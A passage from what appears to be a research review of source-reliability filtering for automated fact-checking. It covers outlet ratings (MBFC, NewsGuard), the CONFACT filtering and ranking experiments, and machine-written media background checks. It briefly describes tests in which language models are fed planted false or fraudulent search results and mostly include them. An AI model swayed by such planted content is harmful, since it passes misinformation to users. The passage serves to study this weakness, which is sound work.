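Besides its scale for factual reporting, MBFC has one from extreme left to extreme right, with separate categories for satire, pro-science sites, conspiracy and pseudoscience, and "questionable" sources. NewsGuard's journalists score sites out of 100 on fixed criteria. FIRE, a free-speech organisation that represents NewsGuard in court, says these include whether a site verifies its information, regularly corrects errors and discloses who owns and finances it.

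Lin and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings before merging them into the scale that Tian and colleagues used, and found that the sets generally correlated strongly. The choice of rater is therefore unlikely to completely change which sites a filter keeps. But a filter also needs a cut-off, and two raters can rank outlets in almost the same order while disagreeing about whether those in the middle should pass. Agreement about news outlets also doesn't help decide whether to keep the law firms, sports databases and local authorities that none of the raters has reviewed.

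Agreement among raters also doesn't rule out a bias they share. Conservative critics accuse NewsGuard of marking down right-leaning sites. FIRE answers that low-scoring sites across the political spectrum have objected to their ratings, and that some of the conservative sites that want the government to step in score lower than their conservative competitors. This shows that a conservative site can score well, but not that the average score is fair. In fact-checking, a biased filter could remove more of the evidence on one side of a dispute. Counting how many pages of each political leaning pass the filter would test this directly. The risk is more obvious with MBFC's second scale, since a filter that uses it rejects some outlets for their politics alone.

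In the United States, the charge of bias has led to government action. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded records about NewsGuard's rating system, methods and journalistic materials, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The investigation concerned alleged advertising boycotts of conservative websites, according to Bloomberg Government's *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts* (2026). The FTC also approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on terms that effectively barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard's services.

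NewsGuard sued the FTC on 6 February 2026. In its complaint, NewsGuard accuses the agency of using its power to "censor speech simply because it disagreed with NewsGuard's judgments", and the FTC calls the accusations "untethered from both law and fact", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The agency told the court that it was investigating collusion in digital advertising and that NewsGuard could not show retaliation, according to Law360's *NEWSGUARD TECHNOLOGIES v. FEDERAL TRADE COMMISSION et al*. In April the FTC (2026) and a coalition of states took action against the largest advertising agencies over alleged collusion.

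In August 2025 a judge blocked a similar FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, and found a retaliatory motive, according to R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*. Appeal judges also pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on how the investigation and the merger terms had harmed the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The R Street Institute, which sides with NewsGuard, writes that the FTC has since dropped its year-long action. The dispute was about advertisers, not fact-checking software, but developers who rely on one company's ratings should allow for the chance that the company's customers will come under similar pressure.

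### Documents that no outlet rating covers

Professional fact-checkers use many sources that are not news outlets. In *The Case for Assessing Claim Difficulty in Automatic Fact-Checking*, Singh, Das and colleagues (2021) compared the websites that PolitiFact cites with the top 50 Bing results for each claim. On average, fewer than 10% of the cited domains appeared in the results.

Government sites did especially badly in Bing's results. The Congressional Budget Office was the 12th most cited domain at PolitiFact but ranked 1,196th in Bing, and the US Senate's site was 16th at PolitiFact but 9,367th in Bing. The search therefore missed some of the evidence before any ratings were applied. Singh and colleagues searched for the exact wording of each claim. Current systems use better queries and should find more.

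PolitiFact's citations are also spread over a very large number of sites. The 18 most cited domains account for only 28% of the citations, and each of the others accounts for 0.6% or less. A list of well-known outlets would cover the most cited domains but few of the others.

A filter based on news ratings can lose useful evidence from sites that are not news outlets. For example, the television presenter Nancy Grace said that premeditation, in murder cases like that of the South African athlete Oscar Pistorius, can form "in the twinkling of an eye". PolitiFact rated the claim "mostly false", largely because the case fell under South African law, and cited a South African law firm's web page about a relevant court ruling. Bing did not return that page, and the best pages it found were a transcript of a news programme and a reader's comment about US law. Even if Bing had returned the law firm's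 page, the filter would have had no rating for the firm, and the fallback rule described above would have given its .com address no credit.

A system may be unable to read the right document even after finding it and accepting its source. Singh and colleagues examined 400 sources from domains that PolitiFact often cites and judged 41% hard for software to process, for reasons including tables, paywalls, videos and PDF files.

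Newer systems also tend to favour newspapers. Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2024), in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC*, examined 20 claims that their GPT-4o system had judged and noticed that it often relied on newspapers where the human annotators had preferred government pages. They suggest favouring official sources when selecting evidence. A filter that uses only news ratings would not correct this, because it has no rating for most of the official pages.

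### A trusted-domain list without outlet ratings

Niwa and colleagues built their list for Japan without outlet ratings. They accepted a site if an outside institution had already vetted the organisation behind it. They began with news media and sites with address endings that the Japanese registry gives only to verified organisations. Annotators in a pilot study needed sources outside these two groups, so the researchers added the sites of companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly.

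| Group | What qualifies a site | Pages offered to annotators | Pages used as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry endings | an address for government, local authorities, universities, companies or other incorporated bodies | 7,931 | 539 |
| Media | one of 73 organisations listed by the Japanese newspaper association | 610 | 48 |
| Listed companies | one of 1,029 companies on the stock exchange | 294 | 8 |
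| Wikipedia references | one of 322 domains cited at least twice on selected pages | 1,176 | 72 |

The length of such a list is a poor guide to its usefulness. Listed companies make up most of the 1,397 domains but supplied only 8 of the 667 pages that the annotators used, while the five registry endings supplied 539. National government, local authorities and universities supplied 44% of the evidence, but news ratings would cover few of their sites. The share from news media is uncertain because Niwa and colleagues counted a newspaper with a company address in the first group.

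The list also left far more pages to read than the MBFC filter left for HoVer. Annotators had an average of 9.4 pages per claim, out of a maximum of ten. These came from 30 search results, so at least 31% of the results must have passed, and the true share is higher if the limit of ten excluded other pages that passed. Retrieving more results would also help the MBFC system. If each link still had a 9.6% chance of passing, retrieving 30 results per query instead of ten would reduce the share of queries with nothing to read from 36% to about 5%, though the extra pages would rank lower and probably be less relevant.

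The list is broad, but it is based on who runs a site, not on whether the site's content is accurate. Pages at company web addresses supplied about a quarter of the evidence. One question in the benchmark is whether Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency has recognised the effectiveness of a product called Cleverin, and the manufacturer's own page would qualify as evidence if it has a company address. The researchers excluded blogs, the publishing platform note.com and two fact-checking sites. They also dropped PDF files to save the annotators time, which may have removed some official reports. They did not compare the list with open web search, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

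### What missing evidence does to a verdict

When a filter has removed the evidence, the verdict depends partly on the system's default. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* defaults to "not supported". The *Agentic Multi-Persona Framework* labels a news item fake if only sources of low reliability support it, so it could mislabel a true story that no major outlet has covered. The Japanese annotators used the opposite default for one kind of claim. They marked the statement that the weather agency had *not* announced extreme heat from April 2024 as supported, because no page on the list mentioned such an announcement. That is reasonable if the list includes the agency's own site, but it would be risky with a narrower list.

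Most current systems can answer "not enough information" instead. In a November 2026 study, Pavlíček and colleagues tested how well one such system, built on a small Qwen model, uses that option. They gave it the same claims twice, first with a small store of passages selected by human annotators, and then with the full collection, which was either all of Wikipedia or a large archive of web pages for each claim. They did not remove sources for being unreliable.

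For 39 claims whose correct label was "not enough information", the small Wikipedia stores contained nothing on the subject, and the system got 38 right. For another 26 claims with the same label, the stores held passages about a related claim, and the system got 15 wrong, nearly always by giving a definite verdict. The system could evidently recognise a complete lack of evidence, but it was often misled by pages on the right subject that did not settle the claim. A filter that removes the decisive page and keeps several related ones may therefore do more harm than one that removes them all. This is a risk with a broad list like the Japanese one, which leaves something to read about almost every claim.

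The full Wikipedia collection had the same effect on a larger scale. On all 65 claims with that label, correct answers fell from 49 to 14, while results on the other claims hardly changed. Some of the new verdicts may have been justified, since the full collection could contain evidence that the annotators missed. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check this.

The results on real-world claims from AVeriTeC suggest that a system can sometimes reach the right verdict without a particular page. Annotators had cited web pages for 99 of the claims, and the web archive lacked at least one cited page for 60 of them. With the full archive, the system was right on 38% of these 60 claims and on 33% of the 39 claims for which every cited page was available. However, the model received all the cited pages for only 6 of those 39 claims. Other pages must sometimes have been enough, though the system could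 also be right by answering "refuted", the correct label for two-thirds of the claims.

The same filter could also produce very different numbers of abstentions depending on which model reads the remaining pages. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical passages for a set of claims, 215 of which annotators had labelled supported or refuted. The final answer was "not enough information" for 17 of these claims with one model and for 82 with another.

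## Removing, ranking lower or describing unreliable sources: the CONFACT experiment

Developers who distrust a website can drop its pages, rank them lower, or keep them and tell the model what kind of site they come from. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested all three methods on the same claims in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. Their CONFACT dataset contains only claims on which web pages disagree, so source reliability should matter more there than almost anywhere else.

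### 611 claims with pages on both sides

One of the claims was that the footballer Paul Pogba had retired from international football in response to President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. Google returned an article from Iran's Mehr News Agency saying the comments had reportedly persuaded him to quit. It also returned a BBC article in which Pogba called such reports "total fake" and said he would take legal action. MBFC flags Mehr as untrustworthy. Without information about the two outlets, a model has one page that supports the claim and another that contradicts it.

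To find such cases, Ge and colleagues started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had rated clearly true or false, 566 from AVeriTeC and 2,614 from a similar collection called FactCheckQA. GPT-4 turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, and the researchers kept Google's top ten pages for each question, as of September 2024. GPT-4 then judged whether each page supported or refuted the claim, once from the web address alone (which often contains the headline), once from the text, and once from the text with written reasoning. The researchers used the majority judgment. For 611 claims (19.2% of the total, although the paper gives 17.8%), at least one page supported the claim and at least one refuted it.

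Two annotators then read a supporting and a refuting page for each of these claims, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed a conflict for only 287 of the 611 claims, fewer than half. The judgement was hard for people too, and the annotators' agreement score was 0.586, where 1 would be perfect. Most claims in both sets are false (486 of the 611 and 236 of the 287).

### How each treatment works

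The basic system cuts the pages into passages of up to 256 words and uses a word-matching formula to pick the five that best match the question. A language model then answers yes or no, without the option to abstain.

The filter removes pages from sources rated "low" before the system picks its passages, so passages from other pages can fill the gaps. The ranking treatment keeps every page but changes the score that decides which five passages the model reads:

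score = relevance + β × credibility,

where credibility lies between 0 and 1 and β, set to 0.8, controls how much it counts. A "hard" version first turns credibility into 0 if it is below 0.3 and into 1 otherwise. The third treatment leaves the five passages alone and places a media background check beside each one.

The scores in this example are invented to show how the formula affects ranking. Suppose relevance also runs from 0 to 1, and the Mehr report has a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.2. Its score is 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.06. The BBC denial, with a relevance of 0.8 and a credibility of 0.9, scores 1.52 and rightly ranks above it. But a BBC profile of Pogba that never mentions the rumour, with a relevance of 0.4 and a credibility of 0.9, scores 1.12 and also ranks above the Mehr report. That is harmless here, but if the only page that settles a claim is on an obscure site, an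 off-topic page from a famous outlet can push it out of the top five.

Ge and colleagues ran each treatment twice, once with MBFC's information alone and once with machine-generated ratings and descriptions added for outlets that MBFC does not cover. In the extended filter, a language model rated outlets as high, medium or low in credibility, and it was right about 70% of the time on an existing test set.

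### The filter gained nothing, and the extended filter lost accuracy

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each model answered without writing out its reasoning. The three are small open models from 2024, with seven or eight billion parameters.

| Treatment | Llama 3.1, 611 claims | Qwen-2, 611 | Mistral, 611 | Llama 3.1, 287 claims | Qwen-2, 287 | Mistral, 287 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
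| None | 71.4 | 78.4 | 77.6 | 70.0 | 77.7 | 76.0 |
| Filter, MBFC | 71.5 | 78.4 | 77.7 | 69.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| Filter, machine ratings added | 67.1 | 78.1 | 75.5 | 64.5 | 77.7 | 74.9 |
| Soft ranking, MBFC | 67.8 | 75.6 | 75.1 | 67.2 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Soft ranking, machine ratings added | 70.0 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 70.7 | 77.0 | 77.4 |
| Descriptions, MBFC | 73.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 72.8 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Descriptions, machine-written ones added | 75.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 74.9 | 78.7 | 78.7 |

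Source descriptions raised every model's score on both sets, though usually by only one to three points. Ranking sources by MBFC credibility lowered every model's score. The extended filter lowered Llama's score by about four points on the larger set and by more than five on the human-checked one. Mistral's score fell much less, and Qwen-2's fell by almost nothing.

Ge and colleagues report no significance tests. With the extended filter, Llama gave 26 fewer correct answers on the larger set. Chance is unlikely to explain this drop unless the filter changed more than about 175 verdicts, with new correct answers and new errors mostly cancelling out. The gains from describing sources are less certain, because every one in the table is below five points, and Usmanova and colleagues warn that margins that small may reflect errors in the reference labels rather than a real difference between systems.

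One macro F1 score in the original results is almost certainly a misprint. Qwen-2's score on the larger set is printed as 45.96% with no treatment and 69.87% with the MBFC filter, an apparent gain of 24 points. But accuracy is 78.40% in both cases, and no whole number of correct "yes" answers gives a macro F1 of 45.96% at that accuracy. The same 45.96 also appears one row further down, for Llama. The correct figure is probably close to 70%.

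### How many sources did MBFC cover?

The MBFC filter changed the number of correct answers by at most two in any of the six comparisons, most likely because it removed very few pages. It drops only sources rated "low", and Ge and colleagues mark unrated sources as missing a rating, so the filter seems to have worked like a short block list. They do not report how many of the 2,469 sources in the larger set MBFC had rated, or how many pages the filter dropped.

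The annotators' records suggest that MBFC's coverage of the sources was limited. MBFC mainly rates news outlets, but only 43% of the roughly 1,400 sources that the annotators sorted by type were mainstream news media. The rest were government bodies, non-profit organisations, academic sites, social media and others. MBFC may also have failed to flag most of the misleading sources, which would then have passed the filter. According to the paper's main text, it rated 30% of them as unreliable, but an appendix gives 30% as the share of mainstream news outlets that journalists consider unreliable.

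The missing ratings may also explain why adding machine-made ratings made the filter worse for Llama and Mistral but improved the ranking for all three models. The MBFC filter apparently keeps unrated domains, so extra ratings can only remove more pages. The MBFC ranking may well give unrated domains little or no credit for credibility, which would put a useful page from a local authority behind any page from a rated newspaper. New ratings would then move such pages back up. This explanation fits both results, but it is a guess because the paper does not give the score for unrated sources.

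The extended filter probably removed some sites only because they were obscure. The rating model's instructions allowed it to answer "low" if there was "virtually no information" about an outlet. A small trade journal could therefore get the same rating as a hoax site and be removed.

The experiment treats MBFC's ratings as the ground truth, but *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) argues that they are one person's opinions and do not meet basic standards of academic rigour. If this is right, the experiment is weaker evidence about filtering with good ratings, though its results still apply to the many systems that use MBFC.

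### The false claims that filtering let through

The counts below show how many true and how many false claims each model accepted, out of the 611 claims. They were calculated from accuracy and macro F1, since on most rows only one pair of whole numbers produces both scores. The counts for descriptions assume that each model gave one unusable answer. Qwen-2 is missing because of the misprint.

| Treatment | Llama: true claims accepted (of 125) | Llama: false claims accepted (of 486) | Mistral: true accepted | Mistral: false accepted |
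|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 148 | 90 | 102 |
| Filter, MBFC | 98 | 147 | 90 | 101 |
| Filter, machine ratings added | 96 | 172 | 88 | 113 |
| Soft ranking, MBFC | 95 | 167 | 84 | 111 |
| Descriptions, MBFC | 100 | 139 | 90 | 88 |

With the extended filter, Llama accepted 24 more false claims as true, the kind of error a filter is meant to prevent. False claims outnumber true ones by almost four to one here, so more errors would be expected among them anyway, but the rates also changed more for false claims. Llama's acceptance rate rose by about five percentage points for false claims and fell by less than two for true ones. On the human-checked set, it accepted 14 more false claims and two fewer true ones.

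In Tian and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, web pages helped mainly by confirming true claims, so a filter seemed most likely to harm verdicts on true claims. The difference probably arises because CONFACT was assembled with both supporting and refuting pages for each claim, so when a filter removes a page that refutes a false claim, a page that supports it may remain.

This fits one of Ge and colleagues' explanations for the losses, that filtering can remove counter-evidence. They suggest that the contrast between a misleading page and a sound one may help a model recognise the misinformation. Glockner and colleagues found that professional fact-checkers use something similar when they refute a claim by tracing it to a satirical site. Some of the pages that refuted false claims may also have been on sites that the rating model did not recognise. AVeriTeC's claims come from 50 fact-checking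 organisations, so these sites may even have included some of the smaller ones. Ge and colleagues do not report how many of the removed pages supported the claim and how many refuted it, which would test both explanations.

In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) tested the effect of adding counter-evidence instead of removing sources. They had a model write a negated version of each claim, then compared searching for both versions with searching for the original alone. With Google as the source, searching for both raised accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and on AVeriTeC all five models gained between 0.8 and 4.2 points. The gain may come partly from a more varied search, because some of the negated versions were different claims. For example, "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" became a statement that a surplus decreases it. The result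 supports adding counter-evidence but does not show that unreliable sites supply it.

Ge and colleagues explain the ranking losses differently. They say that the most credible page is often not the most relevant, that a single number loses much of what a written description contains, and that the program producing the number makes mistakes. The first point is convincing, but the size of the loss also depends on β. At β = 0 the formula gives the original ranking, so a well-chosen β should do about as well as no treatment. Ge and colleagues chose 0.8 in preliminary experiments, and it did worse than 0 for every model when they used MBFC ratings. A smaller value might have avoided most of the loss.

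Other formulas limit the damage differently. *RAVE* (2025), a system that detects claims worth checking, scores a snippet as 0.6 × relevance + 0.4 × credibility. This gives credibility slightly less weight than Ge and colleagues do, and no site gets a credibility below 0.4. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies relevance by credibility instead of adding them, so an irrelevant page scores near zero and stays near the bottom even if it comes from a ministry.

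Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested this on ten health questions and 120 documents, including ten false pages they had planted. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The planted pages still took 14 of the 50 top-five places, down from 16, and for two questions they took more than before. The test is tiny, and no model gave verdicts, so it measured only which pages the system found. An "unknown" source also got a weight of 0.35, below a blog at 0.5, so unrated domains would be at a heavy disadvantage here too.

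### Always answering "No"

Always answering "No" would be correct for 79.5% of the questions in the larger set and 82.2% in the human-checked set. Ge and colleagues report results for 54 combinations of model and method on each set. Only six were more accurate than always answering "No" on the larger set, and only four on the human-checked set. The highest accuracy on the larger set came from Qwen-2 with source descriptions and an instruction to ignore misleading passages. It scored 80.7%, which is seven more correct answers than always answering "No" would give.

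Two of the six on the larger set, and three of the four on the human-checked one, used majority voting, in which the model answers once for each passage and the most common answer wins. With Llama, the result was "yes" for only two of the 611 claims, so voting cannot have led it to accept many false ones. Ge and colleagues write that voting often amplifies misinformation when most pages are misleading, but a more likely problem here is that a single passage seldom confirms a whole claim, so most of the votes were "no".

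On macro F1, the program that always answers "No" gets only 44.3% on the larger set, and majority voting with Llama gets 46.0%. Direct answers get 66.1%, or 68.0% with descriptions added. Most of the treatments in the first table score clearly higher than answering "No" every time. Ranking by MBFC credibility still lowers the score for Llama and Mistral, as does the extended filter.

### Step-by-step reasoning gets most of the way

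The paper recommends combining source descriptions with structured reasoning, such as asking the model to explain any contradictions before it answers. A fair test of the descriptions compares this combination with the same kind of reasoning alone. On the larger set, Llama's accuracy was 77.6% with reasoning alone and 78.1% when MBFC descriptions were added, a difference of three claims. The table gives macro F1, in percent.

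| Model | 611 claims, reasoning only | 611 claims, with descriptions | 287 claims, reasoning only | 287 claims, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 68.5 | 68.3 | 65.5 | 66.1 |
| Qwen-2 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 64.3 | 67.8 |
| Mistral | 71.5 | 73.9 | 68.0 | 72.4 |

The best evidence that descriptions help comes from Mistral, which improved on both sets. Qwen-2 improved on the human-checked set, and Llama gained almost nothing. The paper's text says that source information raised Llama's F1 by ten points on the larger set, but none of its results shows a gain that large over a matching baseline. The largest is 3.2 points, from adding machine-written descriptions when the model answered directly.

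Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 71.4% to 77.6% but lowered accuracy for Qwen-2 and Mistral. With reasoning, Llama classified 63 fewer false claims as true, but also 25 fewer true ones, so part of its gain came from giving more "no" answers overall.

How the system split up the pages affected accuracy more than any treatment of sources did. On the human-checked set, Llama's accuracy with source descriptions fell from 72.8% when it read five passages to 62.4% when it read five sentences. Giving Llama ten passages instead of five did not help.

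Human readers also gained little from source descriptions. Four researchers judged a sample of 20 claims and were right on 49.5% with no source information, 50.3% with MBFC descriptions, and 48.5% with machine-written descriptions added. They often answered "unsure". There were too few judgements for these differences to be meaningful.

These results all come from a difficult minority of claims, 611 of the original 3,180. Llama gave 11 more correct direct answers on these claims when the sources were described. If the descriptions didn't change its verdicts on the other claims, its overall accuracy would rise by about a third of a percentage point.

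Evidence leaked from fact-checkers' articles probably also raised every method's scores. Ge and colleagues searched for evidence after fact-checkers had rated the claims, and they mention no step that removed those articles. One of their examples includes evidence from the fact-checker Full Fact that supports the correct answer.

### Newer models

Ge and colleagues ran one check with a stronger model, GPT-4o mini. Source descriptions raised its accuracy from 78.2% to 79.1% when it reasoned step by step. Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison of filtering, ranking and describing with a current model, but a follow-up from September 2026 uses the same claims.

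In *CoVer*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on GPT-4o with the same evidence. The source-description method was right on 80.8% of the larger set and 75.9% of the human-checked set. Their own method, CoVer, was right on 89.4% and 88.4%, well above the accuracy of the program that always answers "No". CoVer also had a higher macro F1 than the source-description method, with 83.1% compared with 74.2% on the larger set and 77.1% compared with 62.5% on the human-checked set.

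CoVer has the model decide whether each page supports or refutes the claim, and score the page from 0 to 1 on four things: how directly it addresses the claim, whether it concerns the same people, places, dates and numbers, how reliable its source is, and how much factual content it has. The page's weight is the average of the four scores. CoVer adds up the weights on each side, picks the heavier side, and checks that the best pages on that side establish the claim. If they do not, the verdict is "refuted". In the Pogba case, the Mehr article would get a lower weight because of its source, and perhaps also because it repeated what others had reported.

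Source reliability is one of four considerations, and probably not the decisive one. When Zhang and colleagues gave CoVer plain text without the structured source details, its scores on both CONFACT sets did not change. Most of the improvement seems to come from judging pages one at a time and demanding direct support. The strict default also helps when most claims in a collection are false, but CoVer still missed nearly half of the true claims in the human-checked set.

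Newer models still seem to need information about sources. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news outlet gave a different figure. The models changed their answers by nearly the same amount for reliable and unreliable outlets, and an outlet's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability. Larger and more recent models did no better. Simple instructions, such as asking the model to rate the source first, helped. Naming an outlet is therefore not enough, which supports describing the outlet as well.

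Describing a source's reliability still leaves the misleading page in the prompt, where it can persuade the model. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), all six models, including GPT 5.4, criticised a claim with impossible statistics when they read it alone. When the same claim appeared among four sources, the impossible statistics swayed them about as much as valid ones did.

Source descriptions also don't always prevent repetition from influencing a model. In some of the errors that Ge and colleagues examined, three sources of low credibility outweighed one authoritative source, even though the model had descriptions of them. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested the effect of repetition on 13 open models, using invented facts and sources. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's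 information could reverse the preference. When a propaganda network publishes one story on dozens of sites, a filter that covers those sites has an advantage over descriptions because it removes the copies before they reach the model.

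## Leaving the judgement to the model: source descriptions and page screening

On the CONFACT claims, source descriptions did slightly better than filtering. But somebody has to write them, and MBFC has reviewed only several thousand outlets. Researchers have therefore used language models to write the descriptions, rate the outlets, or read each page and discard the suspect ones. None of these methods rejects a page just because its website is on no list, so a page from a town council or a trade journal may still be used as evidence.

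### How a model writes a media background check

In early experiments, Schlichtkrull (2024) found that a popular chatbot denied Syrian war crimes after reading a page from Syrian state news. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* proposes giving the model what a historian or journalist would want to know about such a source. A media background check should include any fact that could change how much some reader trusts the outlet, such as who owns it, who funds it and which of its stories fact-checkers have found false. Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 MBFC reports as examples and deleted their bias and credibility ratings, leaving only the prose.

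To write a new check, a language model first describes the outlet from its training data. A program then runs seven standard searches on different aspects of the outlet and takes the top 30 Google results for each, skipping MBFC and any site that links to it. A smaller model extracts answers to preset questions from these pages, and the language model adds the answers to its description one at a time. For Natural News, a conspiracy and pseudoscience site, GPT-3.5 produced a description that named the founder, mentioned his income from health supplements and listed fact-checkers that had flagged the site.

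Schlichtkrull broke the MBFC reports into single facts and counted how many of them the machine-written checks also contained. GPT-3.5 recovered 22.7% of the facts from memory and 26.1% with search, and it contradicted about 6%. The scoring is rough, since MBFC's own reports scored only 84.1% when compared with themselves, but the machine-written checks clearly left out most of what the human reviewers included. In ten checks he examined by hand, the most common omissions were names, such as the editor's. The checks also omitted three failed fact-checks, which matter more.

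### Eleven readers, ten questions

Eleven language technology researchers tested the checks on 20 questions, half on controversial subjects and half on known misinformation from AVeriTeC. Each question came with two web pages that disagreed, both from the first page of Google results.

Each participant answered ten questions with both pages available, some with a background check and some without. Participants rated the difficulty of deciding which source to trust at an average of 1.95 with a check and 2.88 without, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). The checks had no statistically significant effect on how hard participants found the questions to answer. These ratings reflect how the task felt, and a reader can feel sure and still be wrong. In the CONFACT study, Ge and colleagues scored people's answers and found that source descriptions hardly changed the share that was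 correct.

The test with a retrieval-augmented model used only 20 pairs of question and page, drawn from the remaining ten questions. For each pair, GPT-4 answered the question from that page alone, once with a check and once without. Participants compared the two answers 220 times. They preferred the one written with a check 165 times and the other 26 times, and they also felt less misled by it. When asked which answer gave a better understanding of the topic, they chose the one with a check 69 times and the other 56 times, with 95 ties. Schlichtkrull reports this as a significant advantage, but chance could easily produce a split of 69 to 56. All 220 comparisons also concern the same 20 pairs, so a few striking examples could account for much of the result.

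Schlichtkrull's *Attacks by Content* later tested more models, 19 in all, on 60 invented scenarios in which a search returns a false or fraudulent document. Each model had to decide whether to include the document in a summary for the user. Without help, the models included 89% of the documents on average. Giving them a sentence that refuted the document lowered the average to 39%, and giving them a critical background check lowered it to 15%. With the check, Claude Sonnet 4 included 2% of the documents, but Gemma 3 27B still included 50%.

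These rates cover only bad documents, each with a critical description that Schlichtkrull prepared. A model that dropped everything from a criticised source would get a perfect score by behaving exactly like a source filter. For fact-checking, it matters just as much whether the model still uses a true page from an outlet with a poor record. The small gains in verdict accuracy on CONFACT suggest that models sometimes use such pages.

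### MEDIAREF: the same task without the search bill

Running several searches for every outlet costs money, and search results change over time, so two teams testing the same model may get different descriptions. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, July 2026) addresses both problems with a store of 21,921 saved web documents about 200 outlets, intended for public use. A model can search the store instead of a paid search service, and every team works from the same pages.

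The table gives the share of MBFC's facts that each model recovered, and the share on which its description and MBFC's contradicted each other.

| Model | Facts recovered from memory | Facts recovered with the store | Contradictions with the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28.3% | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.0% | 29.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.8% | 27.8% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.1% | 27.5% | 10.4% |
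| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.7% | 27.0% | 7.2% |

GPT-5 mini made the fewest errors but recovered no more than Mistral 7B, a small open model, did from memory. The store added at most three percentage points, a small gain given that Nichols and colleagues had also included the outside pages that MBFC's own reports cite, many of which an ordinary search could miss.

Two of the researchers then rated 108 descriptions by hand. Most were clear and relevant, but those of local news outlets contained little that would help a reader decide whether to trust the outlet. Of these 34 descriptions, 71% scored 0 or 1 out of 3 for informativeness. In one, Mistral noted that there was no public record of The Jackson Sun failing a fact-check, which is weak evidence of reliability because the same is true of nearly every small newspaper and would be true of a new hoax site.

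Machine-written descriptions therefore have much the same gap as ratings. All 200 outlets already had an MBFC report, and outlets without one are probably even harder to describe, yet those are the outlets a system most needs help with. Of the 40 sources in Schlichtkrull's tests with readers, 11 had no MBFC report, and another nine had one that was incomplete or lacked crucial information.

The descriptions are also long enough to be a practical problem. GPT-5 mini's had a median of 458 words, partly because the model added comments on how far the evidence could be trusted. Ten sources would add more than 4,000 words to the prompt. Nichols and colleagues measured the quality of the descriptions but not their effect on verdicts, so MEDIAREF does not show whether they would improve verdicts enough to justify their length.

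### Asking the model what it thinks of an outlet

Asking a model for a score is much cheaper. Yang and Menczer (2023) tested this approach in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, whose latest version covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Given only a web address, each model had to rate the site from 0 to 1, or decline if the site was unfamiliar. Yang and Menczer compared the answers for 7,523 news sites with the merged expert ratings of Lin and colleagues.

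The Spearman correlation is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. On this measure, the models averaged 0.50 with the human experts and 0.79 with each other. The high agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because they probably learned about the outlets from much the same text. Averaging several models' ratings would therefore repeat the errors they share.

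Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, while smaller ones tended to guess. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. A filter using such a score would rate a medical charity on the reputation of an animal rights group.

Seven of the nine models also showed a significant bias towards left-leaning outlets. Yang and Menczer measured this by subtracting the experts' rating from the model's, so that a difference in the experts' own scores for left and right would not count as bias. Instructing a model to answer as a Republican reversed the bias, and instructing it to answer as an Independent reduced it. A developer can therefore reduce or introduce bias with one line in the prompt.

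*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern relative to NewsGuard's ratings, with models tending to class right-leaning outlets as unreliable and centrist and left-leaning ones as reliable. Both studies measure the models' political bias against human ratings, so if the raters are biased, the models' true bias could be larger or smaller than measured.

Newer measurements don't settle whether models have improved. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.26 to 1.00) between a model's assessments of news brands and MBFC's ratings, but it covers only eight brands. In *NewsBench* (October 2026), an AI judge applied written standards to the sources in AI-generated news answers. Measured against expert labels, its macro F1 was 0.95 for spotting state-controlled sources and 0.75 for source quality in general. *The Synthetic Web* (2026),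 a simulated internet for testing AI agents, leaves out sites of medium credibility because models in pilot tests struggled to tell them from good and bad ones. Models seem most dependable on sites with a very clear reputation, which existing lists already cover.

Checking how a model rates sources may not show a developer how it will weigh their evidence. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models which of two sources was more credible, then compared the answers with the source each model had favoured when the two gave conflicting facts. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the opposite of the actual one. Gemma 3 27B favoured facts from younger people, but rated older people as more credible when asked.

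### Screening pages by what they contain

A judgement of an outlet applies to all its pages. In content screening, a model instead reads each search result and removes those that look unreliable, whoever published them. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested this on search agents, which are language models that can search the web before answering. The study examined what these agents do when one of their search results is bad.

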